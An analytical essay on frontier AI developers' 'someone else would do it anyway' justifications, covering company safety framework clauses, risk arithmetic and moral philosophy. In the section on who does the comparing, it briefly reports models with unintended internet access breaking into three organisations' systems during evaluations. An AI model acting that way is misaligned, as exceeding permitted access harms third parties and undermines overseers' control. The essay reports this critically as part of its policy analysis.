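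The August document also disclosed an internal system called Model 2, which appears to be stronger than Anthropic's best released model. Anthropic doesn't plan to release it, but Axios notes that the company isn't slowing its development work in general. Anthropic therefore has options besides carrying on or shutting down. Keeping a model private prevents customers from misusing it, but Anthropic can still use it to speed up research. Mowshowitz suggests several possible reasons for the decision, including that Model 2 may simply be specialised for internal work.

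### Other developers' clauses

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also made their precautions depend on what others do. The table lists the main provisions in their 2025 frameworks, which the companies may have since revised.

| Company and framework | How other developers can affect its precautions |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | If OpenAI confirms that a rival has released a system with dangerous capabilities and no comparable safeguards, it may reduce its own. It must judge that this won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and remain more protective than the rival. |
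| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) | Google treats some protections as recommendations for the whole industry. Whether it adopts them may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones. |
| Meta, Frontier AI Framework (February 2025) | Meta reserves its highest risk level for a model that would uniquely enable a catastrophic attack. |

OpenAI's clause has the clearest conditions, and Google's leaves the most to the company's discretion. Meta includes the comparison in its definition of danger. If a rival's model already makes an attack possible, an equally capable model from Meta may not count as uniquely enabling it, even though it would give attackers a second source.

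The EU's Code of Practice lets a company do a lighter assessment of a new model if the company can show that the model is at least as safe as a reference model whose risks were already acceptable. The company also has to know a lot about how the reference model works, so it will usually choose one of its own. Under this rule, unlike the companies' clauses, a rival's poor safeguards don't lower the standard.

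A clause that lets a company relax its safeguards also needs a stronger justification than a decision to stay in business. In the earlier invented example, the developer adds 1.0 point of risk, and the risk without it would be 1.2 points. If it relaxes its safeguards until it adds 1.2 points itself, its presence no longer reduces risk, and the comparison no longer justifies staying in business.

OpenAI's condition that it remain more protective than the rival would not prevent this on its own. The developer could let its risk rise to 1.4 points and still be safer than its replacement, which would add 1.5 points for the same work. Its contribution would then be 1.4 − 1.2 = +0.2 points. The condition that overall risk must not meaningfully increase is therefore more important, but much harder for outsiders to check.

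### Why the claims don't add up

Suppose five developers each add 2 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe. If any of them stopped, the others would take over 95% of its work and do it equally carefully. Each can correctly calculate its contribution:

2 − (0.95 × 2) = 0.1 points

The five contributions add up to 0.5 points, but the total risk is about 10 points (9.6 if the risks are independent), and no developer's calculation includes the remaining 9.5 points.

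This is because each calculation assumes that the other four developers continue and expand, an assumption that fails if all five stop. The next table shows what happens if the developers leave one after another and those remaining absorb 95% of the lost work each time.

| Departure | Reduction in risk | Risk remaining |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.10 points | 9.90 points |
| Second | 0.12 points | 9.78 points |
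| Third | 0.16 points | 9.61 points |
| Fourth | 0.24 points | 9.37 points |
| Fifth | 9.37 points | 0 |

Nearly all of the reduction in risk comes when the last developer leaves, because nobody is left to replace it. That developer is no more dangerous than the others for the same amount of work.

One way to divide the total is to average each developer's contribution over every possible order of departure. Economists call this average the Shapley value. The five developers are identical, so each gets 2 of the 10 points. This may be a fair way to divide responsibility, or to set a tax or an insurance premium. But it doesn't predict the effect of one developer stopping tomorrow, which would still reduce risk by only 0.1 points.

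The example probably exaggerates how easily others fill the gap when several developers leave. One developer might absorb a fifth of the industry's work, but it would struggle to find the chips and staff to absorb four fifths. If others took over a smaller share of the lost work as more developers left, an agreement between three of the five could achieve much more than the table suggests.

Developers' claims can also contradict each other. Each of the five might say that its replacement would be more dangerous. If the replacements come from the same five companies, at least one of these claims must be false, because the riskiest developer has no riskier rival to replace it.

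#### The case for carrying on anyway

A developer can accept all of this and still say that stopping alone would do no good. In the example it would be right, because 99% of the risk would remain. If the replacements were also 10% riskier than the developer for the same work, the developer's net contribution to the risk would be 2 − (0.95 × 2.2) = −0.09 points, so stopping would make the world slightly more dangerous. Anthropic adds in its policy that a careful developer that stopped would no longer be able to do safety research at the frontier.

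The arithmetic therefore doesn't show that any one developer should close, but it does show that five individually defensible decisions can produce a total risk that none of the five developers has defended. "We cannot reduce this risk alone" is a reason not to stop alone, but not a reason to oppose a rule that would stop all five. A developer that sincerely gives this reason should want such a rule. Williams and Freund criticise Anthropic on this point, saying that its efforts to promote stronger regulation seem to lag behind its own reasoning, though they recognise that the political situation makes this difficult.

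#### How standards can slide

Total risk can also rise when companies judge their own risk against each other's. Suppose two companies start with equal risk, and each considers a risk up to 5% higher than the other's to be insignificant. They take turns relaxing their safeguards as far as this allows. After 15 turns, the risk from the company that moved last has doubled, although neither company ever exceeded the other's risk by an amount it considered significant.

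A rule like OpenAI's, which requires a company to remain more protective than its rival, would stop this particular decline. If every company followed it, the least careful company's current level would be the minimum. But they could all still move down towards that minimum, and a company without such a rule could keep lowering it.

Mistakes can start the same process. Suppose each of five companies has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that a rival has abandoned its safeguards. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%. If that company then relaxes its safeguards, the other four can correctly say that a rival has weaker protections, and may relax theirs too. OpenAI's requirement to confirm the facts first makes such a mistake less likely, but companies keep much of the relevant evidence secret.

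### George the chemist

The philosopher Bernard Williams discussed a very similar choice in his essay *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973). In his example, George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry. He is in poor health, has small children and can't find a job. An older chemist offers to get him one in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George says he can't accept because he opposes such weapons. The older man answers that the laboratory will exist whether or not George joins, and that if he refuses, the job will go to another young chemist without such scruples, who will push the research forward with more zeal.

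In the formula, the filled share is 1 and the replacement is riskier, so George's contribution is negative. A utilitarian, who judges actions by their overall consequences, would therefore conclude that he should take the job.

Williams accepted the facts of the case but thought this was the wrong way to decide. He objected to the idea that George is as responsible for what the other chemist would do as for what he does himself. He also thought it unreasonable to treat George's deepest convictions as just one more preference, to be set aside whenever other people's plans changed the calculation. Someone who lived that way would lose his integrity, because his actions would no longer come from what he believed in.

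An obvious objection is that George's integrity does nothing for the people these weapons might kill. If he could slow the research by taking the job, refusing might look like putting his conscience ahead of their lives. Williams later answered the charge of moral self-indulgence by distinguishing a person who cares about not making weapons from one who cares about being the sort of person who doesn't make them. George's refusal is self-indulgent only if he mainly cares about his self-image. This defends his motives, but it may not satisfy anyone who thinks the decision should depend on what happens to the victims.

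The example also makes the comparison unusually easy. Williams tells us that George would certainly be replaced, and by someone more zealous. In real life, George would have only the word of the man trying to recruit him, who might be wrong.

George also differs from a frontier developer in that he would do good mainly by being reluctant and so producing weapons more slowly, while a frontier developer has to keep up with its rivals to stay at the frontier. If George had to match the other chemist's output to keep his job, he would lose most of his reason for taking it. He would then need some other advantage, such as better protection against accidents or theft, which is the kind of advantage safety ratings are meant to measure.

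Williams's argument also applies more naturally to people than to companies, because a company has no conscience to betray. Someone deciding whether to work at a company could agree that it reduces risk and still refuse, as a matter of conscience, to help build what it makes.

### "It makes no difference whether or not I do it"

Jonathan Glover's paper "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (1975) starts from similar cases, including a scientist who takes a job developing weapons and governments that sell arms because others would sell them anyway. Glover distinguishes the excuse that somebody else would do the same thing from the excuse that a single person's share is too small to matter. People often confuse the two.

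Glover uses a story to test the excuse that one person's share of a harm is too small to matter. A hundred armed bandits raid a village where a hundred people are eating lunch, and each steals one villager's plate of a hundred beans. The next week, each bandit instead takes a single bean from every plate. Each can now say that he has done no villager any noticeable harm, but the villagers are just as hungry as before. Glover concludes that we should hold each bandit responsible for a hundredth of the harm, even if nobody would notice that hundredth by itself.

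This is a good answer to a developer that says the risk it creates is only a small part of the total. It doesn't answer the replacement argument, because in the example nobody replaces a bandit who stays at home, so the villagers keep a hundred more beans.

Glover took the replacement excuse more seriously. He was sympathetic to judging actions by their consequences and wary of an absolute rule against taking part in wrongdoing, because such a rule can put a person's moral purity ahead of other people's welfare. But he thought that people who say their actions make no difference often count the consequences too narrowly. Refusing or accepting may make it easier for others to do the same. Google, for example, recently defended its Pentagon contract by saying that others had agreed too.

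Derek Parfit offered another reply in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Suppose two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot would have killed him. Each can truthfully say that the victim would have died anyway. It would be absurd to conclude that neither did anything wrong. Parfit argued that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm, even if the act makes no difference by itself.

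The five developers are in a similar position, and Parfit's principle explains why "we add only 0.1 points" sounds like an inadequate defence of a 10-point risk. The principle is less helpful to a developer deciding what to do next. If the other four will carry on regardless, the fifth can't tell whether closing would help anyone just by knowing that the group is doing wrong. The principle gives the developer a reason to accept its share of the blame and seek an agreement with the others, but not necessarily a reason to close.

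### Who does the comparing

In each of these clauses, the developer that benefits from the comparison also makes it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a Risk Report is adequate. The company also judges whether the industry-wide risk is high and whether its rivals played a "major role" in a decision, which determines whether the board has to approve that decision.

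Anthropic must obtain an outside review only if a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and has significant redactions. Since April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust has also been able to request one, but Mowshowitz notes that it didn't do so for the August report. He says Anthropic "cannot be objective" about whether its own work passes a cost-benefit test. The same is true of any developer whose staff and investors would lose a great deal if its work failed the test.

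Even an honest company may not know its own level of risk. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month failure that Anthropic disclosed in August. According to Mowshowitz, the chats involved about 50,000 people. He also says that Anthropic's models had unintended internet access in 141,006 evaluation runs, including those in which they broke into three organisations' systems. Anthropic discovered this only when the incidents at OpenAI prompted it to review old tests.

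Anthropic deserves credit for publishing these failures, and other developers may have similar ones that they haven't found or disclosed. But the failures show how uncertain even a developer can be about R_D, its own risk. It knows much less about R_R, the risk from its rivals, because it can't inspect their logs, security or unreleased models. It may underestimate its advantage if it finds its own mistakes but can't see theirs, and it will overestimate its advantage if it assumes they have only the safeguards they advertise.

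Outside reviewers can do better on at least some of this. METR saw unpublished material before judging Anthropic's section on automated research, and it expected Anthropic to revise the public version after the review (METR, 2026). But a reviewer with access to one company can check only that company's side of the comparison. Checking the whole claim would require similar access to the likely replacements, including those that refuse to answer a survey.

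Anthropic says in its policy that it would probably be best for third parties to oversee all the relevant frontier developers and decide whether their safety arguments are good enough. An overseer with that authority could compare developers using the same evidence for each. It could also limit the total risk, which no developer can do by comparing itself with the others.
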